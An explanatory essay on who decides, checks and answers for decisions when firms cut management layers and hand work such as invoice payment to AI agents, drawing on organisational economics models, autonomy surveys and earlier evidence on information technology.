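# Accountability for AI decisions in flatter firms

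## What does it mean to decide, check and answer for a decision in a firm?

Accountability for AI decisions in a company concerns who must explain a decision that software made or shaped, and who bears the consequences if it was wrong. Companies have mostly settled this through hierarchy: a manager assigns work, checks some of it and takes the blame when it goes badly. Firms are disrupting that arrangement by removing levels of management, which leaves each remaining manager with more to supervise. They are also giving work, and some decisions, to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions toward a goal, such as changing code or routing an invoice, rather than only returning text. The subject draws on the economics of organisations, liability law and a young body of experiments about how people supervise AI. These fields do not always use terms in the same way, so it helps to define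 them with a single example.

### An invoice arrives

It is easy to see who does what when a firm pays its suppliers, because the work mostly has clear right answers. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized firm that puts an AI agent in charge of accounts payable, the bills the firm owes. The firm names the agent Heath Ledger, gives it a job title and lists it on the finance team's workflow chart. When an invoice comes in, the agent extracts the vendor's name, the amount and the due date. It matches the invoice to a purchase order, the record of what the firm agreed to buy and at what price, and drafts a short memo on any discrepancy, such as a missing order number or an unusual quantity. Then it recommends approving, rejecting or holding the invoice.

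Without human involvement, the agent can send the paperwork to the person whose budget will bear the cost, ask whoever submitted the invoice for missing documents, or schedule the invoice for the next payment run. A human manager has to sign before any money goes out.

The firm is invented, but similar products are on sale. Coupa (2026), which sells software for managing company spending, announced in August that its agent for assembling payment batches had run fourteen batches in its first five weeks, covering 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million. This agent also stops before the last step. According to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*, a human or a separate system must approve the release before the money moves.

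Suppose a supplier bills the invented firm $8,400 for goods ordered at $4,800. The agent matches the invoice to a different, larger order from the same supplier, finds no discrepancy and recommends approval. The manager, who has a long queue to clear, signs, and the firm pays the $8,400.

That payment involved, or should have involved, three separate acts. *Deciding* is settling what the firm will do, in this case pay $8,400. *Verification*, or checking, is finding out whether the decision is correct, before or after it takes effect. The manager could have opened the purchase order before signing, or an auditor might find the overpayment in the spring. *Answering* is explaining the decision afterwards, and perhaps facing consequences for it, as when the finance director asks why the firm is $3,600 short.

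The manager who signed the payment will certainly answer for it. She could have checked it but did not. Whether she decided to make it depends on what her signature meant.

### Authority, delegation and blame

Economists distinguish between formal and real authority, following a 1997 model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. Formal authority is the recognised right to make or overrule a decision. The manager has it, since nobody disputes that she may refuse to pay. Real authority is effective control over the decision, and it usually belongs to whoever has the information. If she signs whatever the agent recommends because she has not seen the invoice herself, real authority has moved to the agent, although her job description is the same. Saying that software "decides" in this sense means that its output determines what the firm does, and does not imply that it has a mind.

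The manager got into this position through delegation, which means giving someone else a task along with the authority to carry it out. The person who delegates is the principal and the one who does the work is the subordinate. Economists usually call the subordinate "the agent", but that word now also refers to software. One person can be both principal and subordinate, as the payables manager is when she reports to the finance director and delegates to her clerks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) stresses that delegation does more than divide a job into pieces. It also assigns responsibility and authority, and so brings in accountability for the outcome. The invoice agent can take over the task and some of the authority, but it is much less clear what it could mean for it to take over the accountability.

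Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind also give a reason for where the invented firm draws its line. They sort tasks by how easily someone can check the result and undo it, and they argue for stricter controls on irreversible steps such as executing a trade or deleting a database. A clerk can take an invoice off next week's payment run with one click, but getting $8,400 back from a supplier takes letters and the supplier's goodwill.

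A layer is one level of management between the front line and the chief executive. If clerks are the front line, the payables manager and the finance director make two layers. Span of control is the number of subordinates one manager supervises, so a manager with six clerks has a span of six. There is no settled way to count AI agents towards a span, and Tomašev and colleagues leave open how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. Escalation is passing a problem or a piece of work up to someone else for decision or further review. The agent escalates when it marks an invoice "hold" and sends it to the manager, and the manager escalates when she takes an unusual invoice to the finance director. Each escalation uses somebody's time to get a better-informed or better-authorised decision.

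People often confuse accountability with liability. Accountability means having to explain a decision and bear consequences for it, inside or outside the firm. Liability is narrower and means a legal duty to compensate for harm or suffer a penalty for it. The manager may lose her bonus over the overpayment even though no outsider was harmed and nobody broke a law, so she is accountable but not liable. The reverse also happens. If a clerk carelessly sends a supplier's bank details to a fraudster, the supplier may be able to claim against the firm, because the law generally makes an employer responsible for wrongs that employees commit in their work (vicarious liability). The firm can pay that claim without anyone inside it facing consequences.

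### How a hierarchy holds the three together

Before the AI agent, a clerk would have matched the invoice. The payables manager assigned him the work, checked every file above a certain amount and a few of the smaller ones, and trusted him on the rest. When someone found an overpayment, the finance director asked the manager about it, and the manager asked the clerk. The same few people decided, checked and answered for the decision, and nobody had to plan it that way.

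The manager never checked everything, and the firm could not have afforded for her to do so. Checking only some of the clerk's work was tolerable because other parts of their relationship also guarded against mistakes. She had trained him, knew he was careless with foreign-currency invoices, and could give him fewer of them. He could lose a good review or eventually his job, so he checked his own work before it reached her. The finance director would blame her for his mistakes, so she had reason to be careful about whom she trusted with what. She had picked the clerk, set the rules and could have checked any of his work, which made it fairer to blame her for mistakes she had not seen.

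Actual hierarchies have never combined deciding, checking and answering for decisions this neatly. Managers have always signed things they had not read, and many subordinates have taken the blame for a boss's choice. Still, a person who answered for a decision usually had some control over how others made it.

### Fewer managers, and software with nothing to lose

Removing managers weakens the link between deciding, checking and answering for a decision, because the managers who remain have less time for each one. Suppose the payables manager spends four hours a day reviewing 40 invoices, at six minutes each. The firm cuts a colleague's post and gives her the colleague's queue, and the agent prepares files far faster than the clerks did. If 400 invoices now reach her each day, the same four hours allow 36 seconds for each. She keeps her formal authority, and the finance director will still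 come to her first, but she has lost most of her chance of catching the $8,400 invoice. Approving payments in batches leaves even less attention for each one. Coupa's totals work out at about 171 payments and $1.4 million a batch, so a person who approves one release approves all of that together, though the invoices in it have already passed an earlier approval.

Cutting a management layer also removes a step from the escalation path. A doubtful invoice that used to go to an assistant controller now goes straight to the finance director, or staff don't raise it because they know how busy she is.

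A clerk who mismatches invoices can lose a bonus, but an AI agent that makes the same mistake has none to lose. One manager told Wiles and colleagues in an interview, "It's not like we're going to penalize the AI." The firm can rewrite the agent's instructions, narrow its permissions or replace it, and any of these may prevent the next error more reliably than a reprimand would have. But the prospect of these changes does not deter the agent as the prospect of a bad review deterred the clerk. Wiles and colleagues use the term "accountability wedge" for the gap between the party that people see as responsible and the party that can bear responsibility. They ran an experiment on whether managers check less when a firm presents its AI as an employee.

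It is easier for a firm to replace clerks with an AI agent, or to give its managers more to supervise, than to do both at once. A manager with enough time can check the work of an agent that has nothing to lose, and an overstretched manager can rely on subordinates who care about keeping their jobs. A firm that makes both changes loses both safeguards. It may still be better off if the agent makes far fewer errors than the clerks did, but somebody has to answer for the errors that remain.

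### How far AI agents act alone in late 2026

AI agents can now do much more than match invoices. They write and run code, manage files and complete tasks that span several applications (Anthropic, *Trustworthy agents in practice*, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates a task by how long it takes a human expert. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person around twelve hours. The estimate is rough, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and newer models have since overtaken it. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports further rapid improvement.

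AI models are improving fastest on tasks where a computer can check the result. They did worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. In a firm, a computer can check whether an invoice matches an order, but not whether a supplier's excuse for a price rise is believable.

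Surveys seem to contradict one another on what firms let agents do without approval. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports a survey by the research company Vanson Bourne of 3,600 decision-makers at firms with more than $500 million in revenue. More than half said their teams' AI either works within set rules without routine human review or completes processes without a person's approval. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom now let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Yet only 7% of the 505 senior executives surveyed for HFS Research's *Humans at the Helm of AI* (2026) said their AI operates with high autonomy in critical workflows. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026)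 also cites a survey by the software company Dynatrace in which humans verify 69% of agents' decisions.

Much of the conflict probably comes from the questions. Heath Ledger would count in Vanson Bourne's majority, since it routes and schedules invoices under fixed rules and nobody reviews each step. It would also count among the supervised systems, since a manager signs before any payment. One agent can be autonomous for nine steps and supervised for the tenth, and a single percentage doesn't show which steps are supervised. The answers also reflect what respondents believe their teams run.

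Evidence from the products fits this reading. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented thirty widely used agents and found that several business platforms let a deployed agent start work when an event occurs, such as the arrival of a new email, and finish with no human involved. An emailed invoice is such an event. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on almost a million actions by agents built on the company's models. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop and only 0.8% looked irreversible, but software engineering made up nearly half of the sample and finance a few percent at most, so the figures are a poor guide to an accounts department. The research firm Forrester wrote in 2026 that AI can already do some accounts payable work from start to finish with minimal human intervention.

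Firms are not moving steadily in one direction. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports the share of organisations with autonomous agents that let some changes to live systems through on automated checks alone, or plan to within a year. That share fell from 75% in July to 56% in August.

A person who gives final approval to an AI's decision may not be able to see how the AI reached it. In the HFS Research survey, 53% of executives named keeping a human in the loop among their main ways of building trust in AI, while 18% said that leaders and teams can clearly see how the AI reaches its decisions. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 37% said AI had confused who owns a decision. Both problems would be familiar to the payables manager, who has 36 seconds for each invoice. When a firm cuts managers and hands more decisions to software, who is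 left to check those decisions, and who answers for them if the person who signs them off neither made them nor could have checked them?

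## Why do firms have layers, and what should AI do to them?

A payables manager deals with the invoices that her clerks cannot handle, but the firm could instead train the clerks to handle everything, or hire more people like her and no clerks. One common explanation for having both is that clerks may slack or steal, so somebody has to watch them. Several recent models of AI in firms build on another explanation, that layers reduce how much workers need to know, which applies even if everyone is honest and hard-working. *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) introduced this explanation and showed that a hierarchy makes sense when it is costly to match a problem with somebody who can solve it.

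### Problems that nobody can sort in advance

A firm can't tell how hard a problem is until someone tries to solve it. An invoice that looks routine may involve a disputed exchange rate, or a supplier that has merged with another and changed its bank details. If the firm could spot the hard invoices on arrival, it would send each one straight to the right person, and no one would need to pass it up to a higher layer.

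Knowledge also takes time to acquire. Suppose the rules on import duty take a month to learn and matter for two invoices a year. A clerk needs the full month however rarely he uses the rules, so teaching them to ten clerks wastes most of ten months. The firm does better to teach everyone the common problems, teach one person the rare ones, and let the clerks ask that person.

Each question also takes up some of the expert's time. A firm can therefore pay for more knowledge on the front line or for more experts to answer questions. The mix determines how many people each expert supports. The result is a knowledge hierarchy, a firm in which workers solve the problems they can and pass the rest up to people who know more.

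### How many workers one expert can support

The simplest version has two levels, workers and an expert. The notation here follows *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025), which added AI to the model. Each worker attempts one problem a day. A problem's difficulty is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a worker with knowledge z solves every problem easier than z. He therefore solves a share z of his problems alone and takes the remaining 1 − z to the expert. Each question takes a fraction h of her day, whether or not she knows the answer.

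If she has n workers, they bring her n(1 − z) questions a day, which take up hn(1 − z) of her time. The firm adds workers until her day is full:

h × n × (1 − z) = 1, which gives n = 1/[h(1 − z)].

The manager's span of control, n, is the number of workers she can support. Suppose each question takes a fifth of her day (h = 0.2) and her workers can solve half of their problems alone (z = 0.5). She can then support 1/(0.2 × 0.5) = 10 workers, who together solve five problems a day and escalate five to her.

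Now suppose the firm hires better workers, who can solve three quarters of their problems alone. The span rises to 1/(0.2 × 0.25) = 20. These 20 workers settle 15 problems a day themselves and escalate five. The expert answers as many questions as before, but the number of decisions she never sees has tripled. She still has formal authority over all 20 workers, but they now have real authority over ten more decisions a day.

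A firm can also reach the same span by making communication faster. If a better messaging system halves the time each question takes, to h = 0.1, the expert can support 20 of the original workers, who settle ten problems alone and bring her the other ten. She sees half of the decisions in this firm and a quarter in the other, but both organisation charts show one expert above 20 people, so a wide span does not show who is deciding.

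The expert does not need to know everything. If she can solve 90% of problems, her original ten workers produce nine solutions a day on average, and she spends a fifth of her day on the tenth problem without solving it. A larger firm can add another layer above her, staffed by someone with even rarer knowledge. Ide and Talamàs quote Alfred Sloan of General Motors, who described this kind of work in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

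### Workers who always know when to ask

In this model a worker either solves a problem or knows that he has not solved it, so he never mistakes a wrong answer for a right one. This is why the tripling of unseen decisions does no harm, since all 15 are correct.

In Garicano's hierarchy, the $8,400 invoice could not have caused an overpayment, because a worker who failed to match it correctly would have noticed and taken it to the manager. The AI agent matched it to the wrong purchase order, found no discrepancy and so had nothing to escalate. People make confident mistakes too, so the assumption that workers notice their own failures was never quite true of clerks.

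It matters a good deal for the arithmetic. Suppose one in 20 of the problems that workers settle alone is wrong and nobody notices. With the original ten workers, that makes one error every four days. With 20 better workers it makes three errors every four days, and the expert, whose day is already full, hears about none of them. (Better workers might make fewer mistakes, but they would have to cut their error rate by two thirds just to keep the number constant.)

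The expert could also check the problems that workers solve themselves. If each check takes a twentieth of her day, she spends 0.2 × (1 − z) of it on each worker's questions and 0.05 × z on checking the rest of his work. With the original workers, her span falls from ten to eight. With the better workers, it falls from 20 to about 11, because they solve more problems alone and she has more to check. Much of the gain from more knowledgeable workers therefore depends on trusting them to work unchecked.

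### AI as a worker or as an expert

Ide and Talamàs ask what happens to such firms when they can turn computing power into AI with a given level of knowledge. They call AI "autonomous" if it can do anything a person with the same knowledge could do. A firm can then use AI as a worker, which attempts problems and passes the ones it cannot solve to a human expert, or as an expert, which answers human workers' questions. It can also let AI work with nobody above or below it. No firm in the model uses AI at both levels, because the AI expert and the AI workers would have the same knowledge.

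Computing power is plentiful in this economy compared with human time, so the scarce resource is people who know more than the AI does. AI's effect on firms then depends on whose knowledge it matches. "Basic" AI knows as much as someone who would have been a worker before AI arrived, and "advanced" AI knows as much as someone who would have been an expert. The same system could therefore be basic in a country with highly trained workers and advanced in one without them.

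Basic AI makes routine work cheap, which increases the demand for people to supervise it, so the most knowledgeable workers become experts. The best experts switch to supervising AI, and the remaining human workers have to take their questions to less knowledgeable experts than before. The evidence for this is anecdotal so far. Ide and Talamàs point to a study of investment banks in which junior analysts grew more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks that used to involve the juniors. Advanced AI instead answers questions cheaply, so the least knowledgeable experts go back to routine work.

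The effect on spans follows from the formula. Ide and Talamàs illustrate their results with an economy in which people's knowledge ranges evenly from 0 to 1 and each question takes half of an expert's time. Before AI, the best workers can solve about 76% of problems, and they work for the most knowledgeable expert. Her span averages 1/(0.5 × 0.236), or about 8.5. When basic AI that can solve 42.5% of problems replaces her workers, her span falls to 1/(0.5 × 0.575), or about 3.5. She can still earn more with the smaller team because AI workers cost so little. With advanced AI that can solve 85% of problems, her span rises to about 13.

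Under basic AI, however, the weaker existing experts get better workers and wider spans, because newly promoted experts now supervise the least knowledgeable workers. Under advanced AI, everyone who remains an expert has a wider span. Two managers in the same industry could therefore see opposite changes after the same technology arrives.

In a working version of May 2024, Ide and Talamàs measure decentralisation by how much workers know, and hence how much they settle on their own. They conclude that basic AI leads to smaller, less productive and less decentralised firms, while advanced AI leads to larger, more productive and more decentralised ones. Advanced AI also sometimes leads to firms with very high output in which a single human expert supervises production by AI.

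"Decentralised" has an unusual meaning in that last kind of firm, because no people work on its front line. The most knowledgeable expert in the example always receives two questions in each period, which fill her time. Before AI, her workers settled about 6.5 problems that she never saw. Basic AI cuts that to about 1.5, so she sees most of what her team does, while advanced AI raises it to more than 11. Economists would normally take such a rise to mean that people on the front line had gained authority, which can't be the case here.

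Some AI can only give advice, for technical or legal reasons. Total output is then lower than with autonomous AI, and the gains go mainly to the least knowledgeable workers, who get help without having to compete with the AI for routine work. Responsibility in such a firm looks peculiar, because a clerk can complete a task by following the advice of an AI that knows more than he does. He took the action, but he could not have reached the answer himself and may have no way to tell whether it is right. In the model this doesn't matter, because the AI's advice is correct whenever it has any to give.

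Ide and Talamàs accept that most current systems fall somewhere between full autonomy and mere advice. Their single scale of knowledge is harder to reconcile with current AI, because a system that can finish a long programming task but still misjudge a supplier's excuse for a price rise is both advanced and basic.

### Confident mistakes and the time it takes to catch them

Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, drop the assumption that AI can detect its own mistakes. In the March 2026 version, AI gets a fixed share of its tasks wrong, and a wrong answer looks just like a right one to anybody without the relevant expertise. The firm therefore makes a person check everything the AI produces. People can only check work they know how to do themselves, and finding and redoing a worker's task that AI has done badly takes longer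 than doing it by hand from the start. More capable AI does not necessarily make fewer mistakes in this model, though the main results hold if it does.

The rest is close to Garicano's model. Workers cost more if they know more, experts know everything, and the firm chooses how knowledgeable its workers should be. AI's effect on the firm depends on where the firm puts it, and Xu and colleagues work through four possibilities.

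| What the AI does | Example in accounts payable | Who checks it | Knowledge the firm wants in its workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over workers' tasks | Matches simple invoices itself | Workers | More than before |
| Helps workers with their tasks | Suggests how to treat an invoice that is beyond the clerk | Experts | Less |
| Answers questions in the expert's place | Clerks put their queries to the AI instead of the manager | Experts | Less |
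| Helps experts to answer | Drafts the manager's replies to clerks | Experts | Less |

A firm that lets AI take over workers' tasks needs people who could have done those tasks, because otherwise nobody at that level can check the AI's work, so it hires fewer, more knowledgeable workers. In the other three cases, workers have easier access to expertise, and the firm saves on wages by hiring people who know less.

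Xu and colleagues define the span as the number of workers per expert, and they find that it first narrows and later widens in all four cases. When AI takes over workers' tasks, the span narrows because the firm soon needs fewer workers but about as many experts. It widens later because the workers know so much that they rarely ask the experts anything. If the AI becomes capable and reliable enough, the firm employs only fully knowledgeable workers and the expert layer disappears. In the other cases, the span narrows because less knowledgeable workers bring the experts more questions and more AI output to check. It widens once AI saves more time than this extra work takes.

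The narrowing is sharpest when AI answers questions in the expert's place. Keep h for the time an expert spends on a question and z for the share of problems that workers solve alone. Write v for the time she needs to check a piece of AI-guided work, e for the share that the AI gets wrong, and r for the hardest problem the AI can attempt. For each problem that reaches the firm, experts spend on average

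(1 − r)h + (r − z)(v + eh)

of their time. The part before the plus sign covers problems too hard for the AI, which still come to them as questions. The part after it covers problems that are too hard for the worker but not for the AI. An expert checks each of these and, if the AI was wrong, also explains the right answer. The span is one divided by the total.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this case with h = 0.8 and v = 0.3. With the wage figures they use, the firm does best before AI with workers who solve 65% of problems alone, and each expert supports about 3.6 of them. When the AI can attempt the easier half of all problems and gets one in ten of its attempts wrong, the firm adopts it and switches to workers who can solve only 31% alone. The span drops to about 2.1. The firm saves enough on wages to make this worthwhile, although its experts have far more to do. The span recovers as the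 AI improves, but it reaches 3.6 again only when the AI can attempt about 96% of problems. It never passes 3.8 unless checking becomes quicker or errors become rarer.

The dip is much shallower when AI takes over workers' tasks. With Xu and colleagues' illustrative values for that case, and again one error in ten, the span falls from 3.37 to 3.25 when AI covers 40% of tasks and rises to 5.8 when it covers 80%. The formulas also imply that, when AI takes over workers' tasks, the span narrows before it widens only in firms where workers used to settle fewer than half of their problems alone. When AI helps workers or experts, the span narrows first only where workers used to settle more than half alone.

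Xu and colleagues warn firms against cutting layers in anticipation of later gains, because those firms may run short of experts when there is most to check. They expect the model to fit best where an answer is clearly right or wrong and mistakes are expensive, as in software, legal services and financial analysis. Paying invoices also fits that description well.

### Spans that widen and then stop

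Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, predicts nearly the reverse, that spans widen from the start and eventually stop widening. Farach, who works at Microsoft, assumes that each subordinate takes up a fraction c of a manager's time, so a manager can supervise at most 1/c people. AI shortens the routine part of c, but however much AI the firm has, another part, f, remains. This is the time spent on consequential decisions whose alternatives nobody can easily try out before committing to one. A newspaper can leave short, routine items to AI, for example, but an editor still decides whether to publish a disputed story.

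In symbols, c = f + (c₀ − f)/(1 + γK), where c₀ is the time each subordinate took before AI, K is the amount of AI and γ is how strongly it cuts routine work. One of Farach's illustrations has c₀ = 0.3, f = 0.06 and γ = 1. The manager's span starts at 3.3, reaches 10 when K is 5 and 12 when K is 10, and can never exceed 1/0.06, or about 17. If f were zero, the span would be 37 when K is 10 and would keep growing. A firm with 400 front-line workers would need five levels of managers, counting the top one, at a span of 3.3, and would still need three at the maximum span.

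Farach stresses that the units of K are arbitrary and the value of f is an assumption. Farach motivates that assumption with a benchmark by Pan and colleagues (2026), which tested how well AI models choose between courses of action in software and research projects. The models chose correctly 62.3% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, and 21.0% of the time when it would emerge only after much more work. But they did better with extra training and with advice from earlier attempts, so f may shrink. It also shrinks whenever a firm can try several options at once and keep the best, because the choice then depends on computing rather than judgement.

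### Why the predictions differ

Part of the disagreement is about what counts toward a manager's span. Suppose the payables manager has six clerks and AI takes over the work of four. Xu and colleagues count only people, so her span falls to two. Ide and Talamàs also count AI workers, so it stays at six, or rises if the firm adds more AI. Farach assumes AI can shorten the time she spends on each clerk, so she might keep her six and take on four of a colleague's. A survey asking managers how many people report to them would therefore show the same technology narrowing spans in one firm and widening them in another.

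In the two-level hierarchy, each subordinate takes up c = h(1 − z) of the expert's time, where h is the time per question and 1 − z is the share of problems he brings her. AI that shortens each question reduces h, so c falls, as Farach predicts. But when helping takes less time, it also becomes worthwhile to hire people who know less, which raises 1 − z, and checking the AI's work takes additional time. Xu and colleagues include both effects, which is why c can rise in their model before it falls. Farach includes neither. In that model, the firm does not change how much its workers know, and AI can only save managers time. Ide and Talamàs hold h constant, and spans change in their model because people and AI switch positions in the hierarchy.

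The two models start from opposite points but reach more similar conclusions. Wherever experts do the checking, the span in Xu and colleagues' model also approaches a ceiling, because some checking or correcting always remains. The expert layer disappears only where workers check the AI themselves. The most important thing to measure is therefore how much time managers spend per subordinate on checking and on hard decisions, before and after a firm adopts AI. Farach proposes a test of this kind. Counts of managers and layers cannot replace it, because they do not distinguish a manager who needs less time for each person from one who has stopped checking.

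### Where blame would enter

None of these models includes anyone who has to answer for a mistake, or a supplier or customer who might suffer from one. In the models of Garicano and of Ide and Talamàs, nobody makes mistakes. A problem beyond everyone's knowledge simply goes unsolved, and the firm earns nothing from it.

Xu and colleagues allow for mistakes in their model, but someone always catches them. The checkers never tire or approve anything without checking it, and Xu and colleagues leave complacency to future research. The payables manager would need 40 hours a day to check her 400 invoices at six minutes each, and she has four. A firm in the model would hire nine more managers or give up on the AI, and would never leave her with 36 seconds an invoice. A real firm might, because the harm from a missed error comes later and may fall on her rather than on whoever set her workload. Other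 economists have modelled the choice she would then face about whether to check anything.

Farach comes closest to including blame. Farach suggests that the time f that AI cannot remove may reflect accountability, though it may also reflect uncertainty or differences in judgement, and the model does not separate them. If accountability is part of f, the span of control is partly a matter of policy. For example, if having to explain each subordinate's decisions raises f from 0.06 to 0.10, the most subordinates a manager can have falls from about 17 to ten. A firm therefore needs more managers if it expects them to account properly for what happens below them, and can reduce the number by asking them to account for less.

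It can also keep the duty but change its form. Farach shows that a duty cannot by itself limit a manager's span if it takes the same time however many subordinates she has. Approving payments in batches turns approval into such a duty, because the manager signs once for the whole release instead of once for each invoice. Coupa's agent assembled batches that averaged about 171 payments. Unless the manager opens the files, releasing a batch of that size takes her about as long as releasing a batch of 17, and she is accountable for all 171 payments.

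## What did earlier information technology do to who decides?

Firms adopted databases, intranets and vehicle computers long before generative AI, so economists already have evidence on how cheaper knowledge and cheaper communication change who decides. The two can have opposite effects. Ambassadors once settled questions of war and peace themselves because they could not easily consult their governments, and cheap communication has left them with few major decisions. Cheaper knowledge lets nurses diagnose many complaints that used to need a doctor. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013) use these examples in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* to argue that researchers should stop treating information and communication technology as one thing.

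### Looking it up or asking the boss

Their argument builds on Garicano's knowledge hierarchy, which the payables department can illustrate. Suppose it costs the firm $2 a day to keep a clerk trained in one more kind of invoice problem. If he isn't trained, he asks the manager, and each question takes $20 worth of her time. Training him pays if the problem comes up at least once every ten days.

If a messaging system halves the time each question takes, a question costs $10 instead of $20. Training then pays only for problems that come up at least once every five days, so the firm teaches the clerk less and he asks more questions. A good database has the opposite effect. If it halves the cost of training to $1 and a question costs the original $20, the clerk should learn to handle any problem that comes up at least once every 20 days, and he settles more invoices himself.

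Technology that makes knowledge easier to acquire should move decisions down to workers and increase the number of people each manager supervises. Easier communication should instead move decisions up to managers, who may supervise more or fewer people as a result.

### A thousand factories

To test these predictions, Bloom and colleagues combined two sets of data. The marketing-data company Harte-Hanks had recorded which technology factories used between 2000 and 2006. In the summer of 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers at manufacturing firms with 50 to 5,000 employees. The managers did not know that the interviewers were scoring their answers, and the interviewers knew nothing about how well each firm was doing. Matching the two sources gave about 1,000 interviews at 950 firms in the United States and seven European countries.

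The interviewers asked how much a plant manager could invest without approval from headquarters. They also asked who really decided on hiring a shop-floor worker, introducing a new product, and sales and marketing, and scored each of these three answers from one (headquarters took all the decisions) to five (the plant manager had complete power). Bloom and colleagues put the four answers on a common scale and averaged them. They also recorded whether production workers mostly set both the pace of work and the allocation of tasks, which was true in only 7.6% of firms.

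Two of the three technologies studied mainly make knowledge easier to get. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software combines a firm's records on orders, stocks, machines, staff and finance. If a fire shuts down an exhaust factory's filter supplier, the plant manager can look up the remaining stock, see which orders are at risk and find another supplier without calling headquarters. Computer-aided design and manufacturing software (CAD/CAM) helps workers solve design and production problems. Intranets mainly make it easier for sites to communicate.

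The estimates below compare plants with and without each technology, controlling for country, industry, size and the share of graduates in the workforce.

| Technology | Plant manager's autonomy from headquarters | Chance that workers set their own pace and tasks | People reporting to the plant manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERP | 0.19 standard deviations more | – | – |
| CAD/CAM | – | 10 percentage points more | 28% more |
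| Intranet | 0.19 standard deviations less | 4 points less (not significant) | 2% less (not significant) |

The effects go in the predicted directions but are not large. Bloom and colleagues calculate that if 20 percentage points more firms had ERP, plant managers' average autonomy would rise by about 0.04 standard deviations, the same increase they would expect from a 38% rise in the share of graduates. The CAD/CAM estimates are also based on few cases, because only about 3% of the sample, or roughly 18 firms, used it.

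The opposite signs for ERP and intranets are useful because rival explanations predict a different pattern. If technology had mainly helped plants coordinate with one another, both should have given plant managers more autonomy. If it had mainly given headquarters a better view of the plants, both should have given managers less. And if CAD/CAM had mainly automated workers' routine tasks, workers should have ended up making fewer decisions.

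Such a comparison can still mislead, since firms that already trusted their plant managers may have been more willing to buy ERP, for example. To study intranets, Bloom and colleagues therefore used the price of leased telephone lines, which affected intranet use but had no other obvious link to autonomy. Prices varied between countries because governments regulated telecoms differently. Line prices should matter most in industries that rely heavily on intranets, so the researchers compared the gap in plant managers' autonomy between heavy-use and light-use industries in countries where lines were expensive, such as Poland, with the same gap where lines were cheap, such as Sweden. Plant managers in the heavy-use industries had more autonomy where lines cost more.

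This supports the direction of the effect but gives little indication of its size. Prices predicted intranet use only weakly, and the resulting estimate is a loss of 2.8 standard deviations of autonomy, about 15 times the figure in the table. The margin of error runs from a loss of nearly six standard deviations to a slight gain. For ERP, Bloom and colleagues used distance from Walldorf, the German town where the market leader, SAP, began, as the instrument. That estimate is about ten times the simple one and comes from only 165 interviews. They acknowledge that both instruments are weaker than they would like.

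The study measures who makes decisions but not who checks them, although some of its supporting evidence is relevant to checking. In a separate survey, IT managers at German and Polish firms said that ERP gave top management about as much additional information as it gave middle managers. Headquarters could thus let a plant manager decide more and still look up what she had done. There is less evidence on accountability for decisions. Bonuses averaged about 11% of plant managers' salaries, and managers with more autonomy did not receive a significantly larger share of their pay as bonuses.

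### Colleagues and competitors as sources of knowledge

Communication tools do not always push decisions up to the boss, because colleagues can also use them to reach each other. Gulati, Marchetti and Puranam, in *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations*, followed US public firms from 2010 to 2019. After firms adopted collaboration software, their managerial intensity, roughly the weight of managers in the workforce, fell by 3%. Their job advertisements for non-managers also mentioned skills linked to decentralised work 5–7% more. Intranets of the early 2000s mostly linked plants to head office, whereas collaboration software lets team members decide among themselves who does what. The effect on who decides therefore probably depends as much on whom a tool connects as on how easy it makes communication.

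Head office can also learn from other firms. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2007), in *Technology, Information, and the Decentralization of the Firm*, start from the problem that local managers know more than their bosses but may use that knowledge to suit themselves. When many similar firms have already tried a technology, head office can see what worked for them and has less need to rely on its own managers. The authors therefore predict that a firm will delegate more when it has few others to learn from: when it works near the technological frontier, when firms in its industry differ a lot, or when it is young. Data on French and British firms in the 1990s fit these predictions, though they show only correlations.

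In this model, public information lets head office easily compare a manager's proposal with what happened elsewhere and overrule her if it looks self-serving. The manager loses authority even if she has made no mistakes, because head office can now judge her decision.

### Fewer layers and more control

A firm can also lose layers without its remaining staff deciding more. In a 2006 paper, Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf studied about 300 large US firms, using surveys that the consulting firm Hewitt Associates had run since 1986. By the end of the 1990s, fewer layers separated the chief executive from division heads, and more managers reported directly to the chief executive. Division heads who moved closer to the top also earned more, with larger long-term incentives. Rajan and Wulf took this as a sign that firms were delegating authority to them.

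It is not clear that technology caused the change. Guadalupe and Wulf (2008), in *The Flattening Firm and Product Market Competition*, used the opening of trade to study how tougher competition affected large US firms in the same period. They found that competition led firms to remove positions between the chief executive and division managers, and to raise those managers' total pay and performance pay. A firm that cut layers in 1995 may therefore have been responding to foreign competition as much as to new computers.

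Wulf later doubted that flattening had moved decisions down, and argued in a 2012 *California Management Review* article that flattened firms often had more control and decision-making at the top. Many of the chief executive's additional direct reports ran a function, such as finance or human resources, for the whole company. When a finance chief joins the top team, decisions that divisions used to make can move to head office.

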